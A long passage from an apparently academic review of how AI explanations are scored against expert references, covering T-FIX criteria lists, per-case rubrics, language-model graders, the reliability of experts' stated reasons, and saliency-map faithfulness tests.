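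Havaldar and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash in January 2026. Newer models have since replaced all six at the frontier. Each model explained about 100 cases per task under four kinds of instruction, from a plain request for an explanation to a dialogue in which the model questions itself. The table gives the lowest and highest of the 24 average scores. It gives accuracy only for tasks with right and wrong answers, because the other three tasks are scored by numerical error.

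| Task | Criteria | Lowest score | Highest score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 18 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 24–41% |
| Mass maps | 6 | 0.63 | 0.91 | |
| Politeness | 19 | 0.64 | 0.90 | |
| Supernovae | 7 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 4–24% |
| Gallbladder surgery | 9 | 0.51 | 0.77 | |
| Cardiac arrest | 10 | 0.22 | 0.68 | 39–68% |
| Sepsis | 9 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 32–68% |

Havaldar and colleagues suggest that medicine is harder because it requires models to combine several findings in safety-critical reasoning. Differences between the lists of criteria may also explain the gap. One emotion criterion is whether the overall tone is pleasant or unpleasant, which fits almost any remark about a comment's mood. The sepsis criteria have numerical thresholds, so a claim that advanced age is a risk factor earned only half credit because it didn't mention the cutoff of 65.

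The sepsis list also consists entirely of danger signs, although half of the patients were not at high risk. A good explanation for a low-risk patient would mention normal temperature and lactate (a substance in the blood that rises when tissues lack oxygen). Under the grading instructions, claims that contradict a criterion get no credit. If GPT-5-mini applied that rule to normal results, sound explanations of "no" answers would have scored badly.

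Self-questioning usually lowered the scores. For GPT-5.2 Pro on the emotion task, the score fell from 0.91 to 0.73 while accuracy barely changed (32% and 30%). Explanations that raise questions and doubts probably contain more claims that match no criterion. If so, a model scores lower for voicing uncertainty.

A high score did not guarantee a correct answer. On the supernova task, GPT-5-mini scored 0.89 with the plain request but classified only 19% of the objects correctly, so many of its explanations must have been misleading. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.63, but its accuracy was under 4%, worse than guessing at random among the 14 classes.

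Most of the correlations between score and accuracy were weak or statistically insignificant. The study had enough cases to detect correlations of 0.30 or more, so smaller ones may exist. The labels partly explain the result for cardiac arrest. The criteria concern cardiac arrest itself, but a patient counts as positive in the data if three or more vital signs leave set limits within a two-minute window, so a cardiologist who reasoned perfectly about cardiac arrest could still get some answers wrong.

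### Who checked the scoring

Six annotators checked the output of the scoring steps on 35 explanations, five per task, with two annotators per explanation. They were doctoral students in machine learning who co-wrote the paper, and the experts had taught them how to judge explanations in each field. They rated the splitting into claims 94% accurate, the filtering and grouping 87% and the final labels 92%, counting borderline results as half right.

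Kappa between the annotators was 0.72 for the splitting but only about 0.40 for the other two stages. A low kappa is compatible with high accuracy, because annotators who approve nearly everything will often agree by chance, and kappa discounts chance agreement. If two annotators each approve 90% of labels at random, they agree 82% of the time, so actual agreement of 90% would give a kappa of only (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. The accuracy figures may be too high, because the annotators reviewed GPT-5-mini's labels instead of assigning their own.

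The experts reviewed 10 to 20 examples per task in interviews and largely agreed with the labels, but the paper gives no agreement rate. The astrophysics expert thought that a decline in brightness across all wavelengths deserved only half credit as evidence for one type of supernova, since other short-lived events look the same. The sepsis expert noted that risk factors are not diagnostic criteria and that real diagnosis is more flexible than a set of scoring rules.

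### What a high score can hide

Deleting the last three claims from the sepsis example raises its score from 0.6 to 1. A single sentence stating that the patient is 71, and therefore above the threshold of 65, would also score 1. If the record showed a dangerously high lactate level, leaving it out would not lower the score. In the terms used for highlighted text, the T-FIX score resembles precision and has no counterpart to recall. A second figure, the share of applicable criteria that the explanation uses, would reveal such omissions. If four of the nine criteria apply to the patient, the sentence about age would score 25% on this measure because it uses only one of them.

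Havaldar and colleagues examined coverage only across whole datasets. They used Shannon entropy to measure how evenly the models drew on each task's criteria, and found more even use in the high-scoring tasks. But maximum entropy rises with the number of criteria, from 3.2 bits for the 9 surgery criteria to 4.2 bits for the 19 politeness criteria, so longer lists may explain part of this pattern.

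A criterion can also reward something close to a shortcut. The last item on the sepsis list is whether staff gave antibiotics or took blood cultures within two hours. This is a sensible warning sign because it shows that a clinician already suspected infection, but it is also part of how the researchers defined a positive case. If a model had learned little more than to follow the clinician's suspicion, its explanation could mention the antibiotics or cultures and receive full credit.

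GPT-5-mini receives the explanation, the case data and the model's answer, but no information about how the model produced that answer. The filter that tests whether a claim helps explain the answer uses the same material. Like the overlap scores for heatmaps, the T-FIX score therefore measures plausibility, not faithfulness.

This limits what the results can show about reasoning. Havaldar and colleagues introduce T-FIX to evaluate whether a model "thinks like an expert", and warn that poorly aligned explanations may rest on spurious features. A low score could reflect that, but it could also mean that the model reasoned well and described its reasoning vaguely, or that the list is too narrow. To conclude that models don't rely on expert reasoning, researchers would need other evidence, such as whether the prediction changes when they remove the temperature from the record.

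### Expert agreement as a property of its own

Havaldar and colleagues also have an argument for measuring expert agreement that doesn't depend on faithfulness. They imagine two models that both correctly predict sepsis but give different explanations. The first explanation is the patient's age of 37 and visible distress. The second is a temperature of 102°F, a raised heart rate and the SIRS criteria. A clinician can check the second explanation against the record and accepted medical principles, but can do little with the first, even if it is faithful.

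They therefore treat expert agreement as distinct from both faithfulness and general plausibility, and its weak correlation with accuracy suggests that it is also distinct from correctness. The list is also easy to change, so a hospital whose doctors disagree with a criterion can replace that criterion and rescore the explanations.

This is a reasonable case for measuring whether experts can check an explanation. It doesn't show that checkable explanations lead to better decisions, which the paper leaves to future work. The supernova results are a reason for caution, because an explanation full of expert-approved observations might make a wrong classification harder to reject.

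### Rubrics written for each case

The main alternative is a rubric for each case. The people who write it know what a good response to that case must contain, so they can penalize omissions. In HealthBench, OpenAI's set of healthcare conversations, physicians wrote the criteria and weighted each one, using negative weights for harmful content.

*A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) reviews HealthBench and many similar tools, and describes a study by Ismail and colleagues in which clinicians wrote 25 to 62 criteria for each of five difficult scenarios. Models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32% to 42% of those essential to safety. The T-FIX score could miss this failure completely, because a response that left out an emergency referral could still consist entirely of approved claims.

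A response can also cover most of a checklist and still be inaccurate. In ExpertLongBench, which scores long responses against expert checklists, models covered over two-thirds of the items on average, but the best model's overall F1 was only 33.4%. Coverage was weakly correlated with accuracy. Jiang and colleagues therefore recommend scoring completeness and correctness separately, and capping the total score when a response omits something critical to safety. Their review outlines the field rather than covering it exhaustively, since one person screened the sources and no complete search log survives.

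Medical schools have long used reusable forms as a compromise between a general list and case-by-case annotation. One such form, IDEA, is used to grade trainees' notes on four points: the summary of the case, the possible diagnoses, the explanation of the reasoning and the alternatives. Agreement between graders was moderate in the original studies (0.53 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect) and reached 0.84 with a revised version, so human graders also need a carefully designed list. Jiang and colleagues point out that using such forms means assuming that trainees' notes meaningfully describe their reasoning, which is much less safe to assume of language models. Per-case rubrics don't solve this problem, because they also measure what a response contains, not why the model wrote it.

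Per-case rubrics apply only to the cases they were written for, which is the limitation that led to T-FIX. A general list can replace them for finding claims that experts would consider irrelevant or too vague, but it works poorly for judging whether an explanation left out what mattered most for a particular patient. For example, a patient on beta-blockers may have sepsis without a fast heart rate, and a rubric for that patient could require the explanation to mention the drug.

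### Language models as graders

Both approaches usually rely on a language model to apply the criteria, and these graders do best when the criteria are concrete. In *HelpBench* (2026), a test of advice on privacy, safety and security, the automatic grader's scores correlated at 0.96 with the researchers' scores on factual criteria, but at 0.78 on how the response delivered the advice. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), a study of explanations of software failures, language models matched human ratings 74% to 88% of the time on causes and suggested actions, but only about 58% of the time on brevity. The models also agreed with each other far more than the human raters did, so agreement among several graders is weak evidence that they are right.

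High correlations can conceal disagreement about individual explanations. *XAI-Arena* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.69 between human and language model ratings of explanations, but it first averaged the ratings within 32 combinations of explanation and quality. A grader's scores can also correlate perfectly with experts' scores while every one is 0.2 too high. Raw agreement can mislead too, because it includes agreement expected by chance, which kappa corrects for. Jiang and colleagues cite an audit of 21 grading models and roughly half a million judgments, in which raw agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa.

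Simpler questions make grading more consistent. In another study they cite, replacing rating scales with yes-or-no questions raised average agreement among twelve grading models by 0.45. Havaldar and colleagues first asked for scores in steps of 0.1, but switched to three labels after finding the scores unstable and hard for experts to interpret. *Xpertbench* (2026) instead shows the grader a response that experts have already scored against the same rubric, along with the experts' reasons.

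The choice of grader made a large difference to T-FIX results. Havaldar and colleagues rescored three tasks with two other graders, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and describe the rankings as largely consistent. But on gallbladder surgery, GPT-5.2 Pro came last of the six models with GPT-5-mini as the grader and first with Qwen. On mass maps, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.74 with GPT-5-mini and 0.45 with Gemini. An OpenAI model came first on two of the three tasks when GPT-5-mini was the grader, and a Gemini model came first on two when Gemini was. Three tasks are too few to establish that graders favor models from their own family. We also can't tell from the expert interviews which grader came closest to a specialist's judgment, because the experts reviewed only one pipeline's labels.

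## Are experts' stated reasons a sound standard?

Outlines, highlights and lists of criteria all use experts' stated reasons as the standard for judging a model's explanation. This standard assumes that experts agree with one another, that their stated reasons are the ones that led to their decisions, and that a model's reasons must resemble a human's to be good. Research evidence shows that none of these three assumptions holds in general.

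### How far experts agree about reasons

Experts can agree on where to look but disagree about what they see there. Gandomkar, Khong and colleagues (2022), in *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool*, showed 36 radiologists heatmaps for 20 lung CT scans. The heatmaps showed how much covering each part of a scan changed an AI model's cancer score. The radiologists drew boxes around the highlighted areas and described them in their own words, producing 1,009 descriptions of 41 areas. They agreed on the main label, such as "nodule" or "vessel", for only 5 areas (12%).

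This figure is based on a strict test, because it seems to count only areas where all or nearly all of the radiologists agreed. Each area received about 25 descriptions on average. If every radiologist had a 92% chance of choosing the usual label, all 25 would choose it only 12% of the time. But the study's average agreement rates were also low, at 50% to 72% depending on the type of case. The areas with near-perfect agreement were normal structures such as blood vessels, not the nodules on which a cancer diagnosis depends. The radiologists saw only one slice of each scan, which may have made the nodules harder to describe.

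Experts may also disagree about which of two explanations is better. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave four specialists 50 pairs of written explanations for predictions of death in intensive care. A language model wrote one explanation in each pair from the output of the researchers' new method and the other from the output of a standard attribution method. The specialists judged which explanation had better reasoning in clinical concepts, which was more useful for deciding what to do next, and which was more faithful to the output it was based on, and they could call a tie. Their agreement was at best slightly better than chance, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.04 for concepts, 0.18 for usefulness and −0.06 for faithfulness.

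Ties explain part of this. One specialist called 45 of the 50 faithfulness comparisons a tie, and another called none of them a tie. Yeo and colleagues point out that when two specialists both picked a side on clinical concepts, they picked the same side 68% of the time. But all four specialists favored the new method on that question, often enough that independent choices would match about 64% of the time. The panel's overall preference for the new method may be real, but its verdict on any single pair would be a very poor reference.

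Those specialists were judging other people's explanations, whereas Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2023), in *From Dissonance to Insights*, asked two human rights lawyers for their own reasons. The lawyers read 40 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, predicted whether the court had found a violation of each article the applicant had invoked, and highlighted the facts behind each prediction. Across the 76 resulting pairs of highlights, word-by-word agreement averaged a kappa of 0.24, and the highest for any pair was 0.56. The lawyers also differed in how much they highlighted, averaging 485 and 373 words.

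### Slips, vague instructions and real disagreement

The implications of a low score for the standard depend on why the experts disagreed. They may have made careless mistakes. Researchers can detect these by giving the same expert the same case twice, as Harries (1995) did with British general practitioners in *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*. Xu and colleagues expected few careless mistakes because the lawyers had helped write the instructions and had practiced on ten other cases.

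Vague instructions seem to have mattered much more. The lawyers knew which articles the applicant had invoked, but not whether each complaint was the main one or a secondary one. Kappa was 0.09 on complaints that were probably secondary and 0.28 on the rest. It was also lower for Article 6, the right to a fair trial, than for the other articles (0.15 against 0.26). Article 6 has many parts, and the lawyers said they needed to know which one was at issue. A more detailed form could fix both problems.

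The facts an expert relies on can depend on the question asked. In *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability*, Irish GPs relied more on biomedical signs when they judged how severe a patient's back pain was, and more on motivation and self-esteem when they judged the risk of future disability. Two GPs asked only to mark "what matters" could therefore appear to disagree because they were answering different questions.

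Instructions cannot remove real differences of judgment between experts. Backlund, Skånér and colleagues (2004), in *GPs' decisions on drug treatment for patients with high cholesterol values*, asked 20 GPs to think aloud while deciding whether to prescribe a drug. Some treated a patient's smoking as a reason to prescribe, and others treated it as a reason not to. Perhaps some saw a higher risk of heart disease and others saw a patient who should stop smoking first. Highlights would hide this disagreement, because both groups would mark the word "smoker". Xu and colleagues note that their lawyers, too, may have marked the same facts for different reasons. An overlap score can therefore overstate agreement as well as understate it.

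Xu and colleagues also examined whether the lawyers disagreed because the law itself was uncertain. They expected the two lawyers to agree less on cases that had split the court's judges, but the lawyers agreed more on those cases (0.34 against 0.22). They suggest that the law had settled by the time the lawyers read the cases. Their results link disagreement more strongly to missing information than to open legal questions, although two lawyers are too few to say much about the profession.

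### Do experts know what moved them?

Experts who agreed perfectly could still be wrong about their own reasons. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed psychology experiments and concluded that people often can't report what influenced their judgments. In one experiment, participants wrote an essay against their own opinion, believing they had freely chosen to, and their opinions shifted towards the essay. When the experimenters asked them what they had thought a week earlier, participants gave their new opinion.

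Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain a judgment by applying a theory about what would plausibly cause such a judgment, rather than by remembering how they made it. The explanation is correct when the real influence is noticeable and plausible, and wrong when it isn't. A radiologist would probably mention being swayed by a nodule's ragged edge, but would be less likely to mention being swayed by the previous patient's scan.

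Critics replied that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report, and that some of the evidence rested on unsuitable statistics. Harries describes a middle position: people who think aloud can report what they are attending to, but they have little to report when they recognize something quickly. This is a particular problem for experts, because practice makes judgments quicker and more automatic.

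### Comparing stated weights with decisions

Judgment analysis tests a doctor's stated reasons without relying on introspection. Researchers describe many patients using the same few facts, vary the facts from patient to patient, and record the doctor's decision each time. Hancock, Mason and Murphy (2012), in *Using the method of judgement analysis to address variations*, for example, had eight doctors each consider 45 patients with possible heart failure. Linear regression then finds the weights that best predict one doctor's decisions:

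predicted decision = constant + w₁ × fact₁ + w₂ × fact₂ + w₃ × fact₃ + …

To test a doctor's self-knowledge, researchers also ask how much each fact mattered, often by having the doctor divide 100 points among the facts. They then compare the two sets of weights.

Suppose a GP rates the likelihood of prescribing a cholesterol drug from 0 to 100 for eight patients, who cover every combination of three facts:

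| | Nonsmoker under 65 | Nonsmoker 65 or over | Smoker under 65 | Smoker 65 or over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Normal cholesterol** | 10 | 18 | 22 | 30 |
| **High cholesterol** | 70 | 78 | 82 | 90 |

The average rating is 80 with high cholesterol and 20 with normal cholesterol, a difference of 60. The same calculation gives 12 for smoking (56 against 44) and 8 for age (54 against 46). Because every combination appears exactly once, these differences are the regression weights. They add up to 80, so cholesterol has 75% of the total weight, smoking 15% and age 10%.

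Now suppose the GP assigns 40 points to cholesterol, 35 to smoking and 25 to age. The GP ranks the facts correctly, and the correlation between the two sets of weights is 0.80, but the GP nearly halves the importance of cholesterol and more than doubles that of each of the other two. If the stated weights were accurate and the three facts together still added 80 rating points, cholesterol would add 32, smoking 28 and age 20. An older smoker with normal cholesterol would then get a rating of 58 instead of the 30 the GP actually gave, and a younger nonsmoker with high cholesterol would get 42 instead of 70.

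An AI model could imitate this GP's decisions perfectly and faithfully report weights of 75, 15 and 10. Its explanation would still look partly wrong when scored against the GP's own account.

### What studies of doctors have found

Harries gave GPs 12 or 13 facts about each patient and found that only about four of them influenced a typical doctor's decisions. The GPs had some insight into their own decisions but overrated the importance of certain facts. Earlier studies that Harries reviewed found the same pattern, with average correlations from 0.2 to about 0.7 between the weights people said they gave each fact and the weights inferred statistically from their decisions. People tend to spread their stated weights too evenly across the facts. In a study by Summers and colleagues, 98% of participants said they had used all four facts available, but only 26% had.

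Kirwan and colleagues tested 89 doctors who assessed rheumatoid arthritis. Weights fitted by regression to a typical doctor's judgments explained 73% of the variation in those judgments, while the weights the doctor stated explained 39%. On average, the stated weights predicted the doctors' judgments slightly less well than giving every fact the same weight, which explained 41%.

Harries also found that the GPs agreed more in the weights they stated than in the weights calculated from their decisions. Doctors may learn the same textbook account and then practice differently. If so, a panel can agree on a list of criteria even if none of its members decides by that list.

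*Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (Harries, Evans and Dennis, 2000) suggests an explanation for the mismatch. Thirty GPs chose which facts to look at before deciding whether to prescribe. Their ratings of what had influenced them resembled the pattern of what they had looked at, but not of what had affected their decisions. In a second experiment, 32 GPs tried to pick out their own policy from a set that included other doctors'. They recognized the weights they had stated no better than the weights calculated from their decisions. Both results fit the idea that doctors know what they attended to but not how much it affected their decisions. A physician who highlights a sentence may likewise be recording that they attended to it, even if it had no effect on their decision.

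Some critics attribute experts' apparent lack of insight to the way they are questioned. People are poor at putting numbers on the strength of a relationship, so asking them to divide 100 points among the facts in a case may distort what they know. Harries cites a study by Ekegren in which people explained their policies to others well enough for the others to reproduce their judgments. Doctors also vary a great deal in how well they describe their own decisions, and some do so accurately. Apparent insight depends on the task too, since someone who always spreads points evenly will look insightful whenever the facts matter equally.

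The regression weights are also limited, because they show which facts vary with a doctor's decisions, and two different ways of thinking can produce the same weights. LIME's simplified model of a classifier has the same weakness. Harries tested two explanations for the mismatch, that it was a side effect of using linear models and that doctors had insight they couldn't put into words, and rejected both.

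### Testing human rationales as if a model had produced them

Researchers normally use sufficiency and comprehensiveness to test a model's rationales. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) used them to test rationales that people had marked in six text datasets, for tasks such as detecting personal attacks and checking claims against Wikipedia. They counted negative differences as 0, and subtracted the sufficiency score from 1 so that higher scores are better on both measures.

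The human rationales often scored poorly. For RoBERTa, the most accurate of the four kinds of model tested, average comprehensiveness was only 0.3 to 0.5. On five of the six datasets, the rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for much simpler models.

Some low scores came from annotation errors. An annotator marked one personal attack in a comment but missed another, so deleting the marked words barely changed the model's prediction, and comprehensiveness was 0.001. In other cases the annotator marked the right words, but the model had not learned what they implied. One model had not learned that a man who "sits" on a couch isn't lying on it, so the marked words alone were not enough for it, and sufficiency was 0.002.

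A score can also be misleadingly high. If a model labels comments "no attack" by default unless they contain an insult, even an empty rationale gets a near-perfect sufficiency score for that answer. Carton and colleagues therefore rescaled the scores using the model's output for an empty text. Suppose its confidence in "no attack" is 0.95 with the full comment, 0.92 with the rationale alone and 0.90 with no text. Sufficiency is 1 − (0.95 − 0.92) = 0.97, which looks excellent. But the full comment adds only 0.05 to the model's confidence and the rationale alone adds 0.02, so the rescaled score is 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.40.

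The rationales did better in a more practical test. On four of the six datasets, RoBERTa was more accurate when given only the human rationale than when given the full text, though sometimes only after retraining on rationales. People had often picked out good evidence, even if a particular model didn't depend on it. Carton and colleagues conclude that researchers can't simply treat human rationales as a gold standard. Most of the annotators weren't specialists, so experts' rationales might do better, but experts would still be marking a text without knowing how a given model processes it.

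### What people can and cannot explain

Tan (2021), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, argues that datasets of human explanations group different things under one name. For example, if the task is to check whether the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997, marking the two sentences that name the album and give its release date provides evidence. Explaining that "it" in the second sentence refers to the album, and that the date applies to its release, gives part of the mechanism linking the evidence to the answer. A third type, procedure, is a rule someone could follow, such as treating two people as married if the words "and his wife" appear between their names. Highlights and outlines are evidence, which in Tan's view does not explain anything by itself.

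Giving the right answer also takes less understanding than explaining it. Most drivers can predict that a car will start when they turn the key, but few can explain why. People leave out steps even when they understand, and they readily explain answers that are wrong. They may also hide the real reason from themselves. Tan cites research on admissions decisions in which people used legitimate information to justify preferences based on race.

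For these reasons, human explanations may be hard to judge. Kunz and colleagues had three raters assess explanations of common-sense questions and of how two sentences relate. The raters agreed much less about the human-written explanations than about those from GPT-2.

### Must a good machine reason resemble a human one?

One answer can have several good reasons. Carton and colleagues found that film reviews often repeat their evidence, so the passages people marked remained fairly sufficient even after many of their words were randomly deleted. Two people could mark different parts of such a review and both be right. If two radiologists can give different reasons without either reason being bad, a model's reason can also differ from theirs without being bad.

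Tan adds that people are a natural standard only for tasks where the model is meant to imitate human judgment. When the right answer doesn't depend on human judgment, as with the effect of a treatment, people may not be able to predict it, let alone explain it. A model may also use valid signals that experts don't know about.

Models can also improve without becoming more like experts. When Xu and colleagues gave their models the text of the relevant article along with the facts of the case, the average F1 across articles rose from about 75% to about 81%. Agreement between the models' most heavily weighted words and the lawyers' highlights stayed low, with a kappa of about 0.12 for one lawyer and 0.10 for the other. Xu and colleagues warn that the models might be right for the wrong reasons. The attribution method may also have missed what the models relied on.

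### Keeping more than one expert's view

A common response to these problems is to have experts agree on criteria together, as the T-FIX panels did. Discussion can correct slips and clarify vague wording. But agreement on a list doesn't show that the experts follow it, as the GPs' stated weights suggest. Experts can also all approve a criterion like "mentions smoking" while disagreeing about what smoking implies.

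Another option is to keep each expert's record and score the explanation against all of them. Suppose two physicians base a diagnosis on sentences 1 and 2 of a case, and two others base it on sentences 4 and 5. No sentence has a majority, so a majority vote leaves no reference. When scored against each record, a model that highlights sentences 4 and 5 matches two physicians exactly, while a model that highlights sentences 1 and 4 shares only one sentence with each physician.

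| | Sentences 4 and 5 | Sentences 1 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| F1 against the union of all marks | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Average F1 over the four physicians | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Best F1 with any physician | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Only an AI explanation's score against its closest-matching expert distinguishes an argument that two physicians would recognize from a mixture of reasons that no physician gave. But a close match becomes more likely as the number of experts grows, so researchers should also score each expert against the others in the same way.

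Researchers can also score against the spread of expert opinion. They can weight each sentence by the share of experts who marked it, or ask whether a model differs from the experts more than they differ from one another. The legal models do poorly on the second test even though the lawyers agree little among themselves, since the models' kappas of about 0.10 and 0.12 are roughly half the lawyers' 0.24. Xu and colleagues, among others, argue that such variation is useful information and shouldn't be removed as noise. Their argument is most convincing once slips and vague instructions have been corrected, because otherwise the spread includes mistakes. Measuring a spread also takes more than two experts. Xu and colleagues mention a dataset with at least ten annotators per item, but those were crowdworkers, who cost far less than lawyers.

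### A standard of good evidence

Expert references are best defended as accounts of what would justify a conclusion, not as records of how experts think. Tan distinguishes between reporting one's own thinking and applying shared guidelines, and only the first requires self-knowledge. A cardiologist who can't say what prompted a diagnosis can still say what evidence would justify it, and colleagues can check that answer against research and patients' outcomes. Nisbett and Wilson's argument and the studies of GPs don't undermine this kind of standard.

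But if researchers adopt this defense, a high score means only that a model's explanation cites evidence that experts accept, and they can't describe it as a sign that the model reasons like an expert. Researchers also have to show that the evidence is good, because a panel's agreement doesn't establish that. And they have to keep the standard up to date. Xu and colleagues point out that case law changes, so a fact that lawyers rightly marked as decisive ten years ago may no longer decide a case.

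## Does agreement with experts show how the model decided?

Suppose every radiologist outlines the same patch on an X-ray, and the patch really is pneumonia. A classifier returns "pneumonia", and its heatmap covers the patch. The overlap score doesn't show that the classifier returned "pneumonia" because of the patch, since the score only compares the heatmap with the outline and doesn't use the classifier's answer.

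### The missing premise

The conclusion needs two premises:

1. The heatmap highlights the patch that the radiologist outlined.
2. The classifier's answer depended on what the heatmap highlights. In other words, the heatmap is faithful.

An overlap score measures how closely a heatmap matches the patch of an image that a radiologist marked. It doesn't show whether the heatmap is faithful, meaning that the classifier's answer depended on the highlighted patch. Testing that requires an experiment on the classifier that is independent of the expert, such as changing the image and recording the new answer. Researchers who accept a heatmap as faithful because it looks sensible to a radiologist are assuming what they set out to show.

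Even if both premises are true, they establish only where the evidence was. A radiologist may recognize pneumonia by the shape and position of a bright patch, while the classifier responds to its brightness. The classifier could then mistake other bright patches for pneumonia when the radiologist would not.

The second premise can also fail when a system's design seems to guarantee it. Some text classifiers have two parts. The first selects a few words, and the second receives only those words and gives the answer. Researchers usually call such highlights faithful because no other words reach the second part. Jacovi and Goldberg (2021), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, invent a counterexample in which the first part has learned to imitate human highlights. It receives a film review that mentions Iran and says the reviewer was disappointed by how short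 the film was. In the invented dataset, "Iran" predicts a negative review better than "disappointed" does, because "disappointed" also appears in phrases like "not disappointed". The first part reaches "negative" because of "Iran" but passes on "disappointed", the word a person would highlight. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would turn the answer positive. The highlight matches the human reference perfectly but doesn't show that "Iran" determined the answer.

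Real systems of this type may also pass on information in unexpected ways. A separate model, given only the positions of the highlighted words in news articles and not the words themselves, predicted one system's answers correctly 35% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This doesn't prove that the system's second part used the positions, but nothing in the design prevents it from doing so.

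### One score for the model and the method

In *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, Weina Jin and colleagues point out that an overlap score depends on both the features the classifier has learned and how the attribution method displays them in a heatmap. If researchers retrain the classifier and keep the same attribution method, a higher score may mean that the classifier now uses more of what experts use. A higher score from switching methods can't mean this, because the classifier hasn't changed.

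The choice of attribution method can greatly affect measured agreement with experts. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) applied eight attribution methods to one pneumothorax classifier. Agreement with the outlined areas, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve for pixels, ranged from 0.024 to 0.224. The classifier was the same, so this ninefold difference came entirely from the methods.

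Agreement with experts also depends on the classifier and the task. Weina Jin and colleagues scored twelve explanation methods on brain tumors and knee injuries. Agreement was higher on the brain task, where the classifiers were also more accurate (89% versus 70%). A method's score on one task only moderately predicted its score on the other.

They also argue, from a causal diagram, that once the explanation is fixed, its overlap score adds no information about its faithfulness. That seems right for a single heatmap on its own, but the diagram, as they describe it, leaves out the image. If the lesion is the best evidence in the image, an accurate classifier probably relies on it, and a faithful heatmap will probably cover it. Agreement can therefore be weak evidence of faithfulness, and how weak depends on how often the heatmap would match even if it were unfaithful.

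### Giving the network random weights

One of Lago and colleagues' fidelity tests replaces a network's learned weights with random numbers to check whether a heatmap depends on what the network learned. Arun and colleagues took the test from *Sanity checks for saliency maps* by Adebayo and colleagues (2018). They randomized the layer nearest the output first, worked back through the rest, and produced a new heatmap after each step.

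The similarity scale ran from 0 to 1. To pass, the final heatmap had to be less similar to the original than the heatmaps of two randomly chosen images were to each other.

This was one of four requirements. Heatmaps also had to overlap with the annotated disease, stay similar when the researchers retrained the same network design, and stay similar when they trained a different design. The table shows which requirements each method met, using the more lenient of the study's two baselines where there was a choice. For overlap, that baseline was the average of all annotations in the training and validation images. For the last two requirements, it was a similarity of 0.5.

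| Method | Overlaps better than the average annotation | Changes when weights are random | Similar after retraining | Similar in another design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | neither | pneumonia | neither | neither |
| SmoothGrad | neither | pneumonia | neither | neither |
| Integrated gradients | neither | neither | neither | neither |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | neither | pneumonia | neither | neither |
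| Grad-CAM | neither | both | pneumonia | pneumonia |
| Guided backpropagation | neither | both | pneumonia | neither |
| Guided Grad-CAM | neither | both | both | pneumonia |
| XRAI | both | neither | both | pneumonia |

No method met all four requirements on either the pneumothorax or the pneumonia collection. XRAI agreed best with the annotations on both collections, so a hospital that chose its method by expert agreement would have picked it, but it failed the randomization test on both. XRAI builds its heatmap from whole regions of the image, and the outlines of those regions probably remain when the learned weights are randomized.

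The average annotation is a useful comparison because it is the same blurry map for every patient and involves no network, so it can't explain a classifier's answer. On the pneumonia images, its overlap score of 0.465 still ranked second out of nine, behind XRAI (0.519).

The team also measured how well the heatmaps from randomized networks overlapped with the annotations. On the pneumonia images, only four of the eight methods did significantly better with the trained network. Two showed no significant difference, and the two smoothed methods did better with random weights. For the other four methods, then, agreement with the annotations was not evidence of what the network had learned.

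The evidence that these methods are unfaithful is weaker than "none passed all four" suggests. Two separately trained networks may rely on different features, and if so, faithful heatmaps for them should differ. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that the heatmaps don't have to be the same. Grad-CAM passed the randomization test on both collections, but that shows only that its heatmaps depend on the weights in some way, not that the highlighted area determined the answer.

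### Insertion and deletion curves

Two other tests keep the network intact and change the image. Deletion starts with the full image. The researcher removes the hottest part of the heatmap, then the next hottest, and records the model's probability for the answer after each step. Insertion starts with a blank or blurred image and restores the hottest parts first. Suppose an image has five parts:

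| Parts removed or restored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, deletion | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Probability, insertion | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

Each curve's score is the area under it, which is 0.27 for deletion and 0.73 for insertion when the width of the graph is set to 1. A faithful heatmap should have a low deletion score, because the probability collapses early, and a high insertion score, because it recovers early. Deletion and insertion are gradual versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, respectively.

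Akter and colleagues used both tests in October 2026 to find out whether heatmaps that agree better with radiologists are also more faithful. They trained a network to sort brain MRI images into three tumor types, once in the standard way and once with an added goal that rewarded the network if its heatmap moved with the image, so that flipping the brain from left to right also flipped the heatmap. They did not use the radiologists' tumor outlines in training. The 3,064 images came from 233 patients, and the researchers repeated the training five times, each time testing the network on patients left out of training.

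| | Standard training | With the additional goal | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 27.2% | 36.0% | Additional goal |
| Mass accuracy | 11.2% | 18.0% | Additional goal |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 | Additional goal |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 | Standard |
| Region removal (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 | Tie |

The region removal test, IROF, divides the image into 70 patches of similar pixels and removes them in order of average heatmap value. The three faithfulness tests led to three different conclusions about a change that clearly improved agreement with experts.

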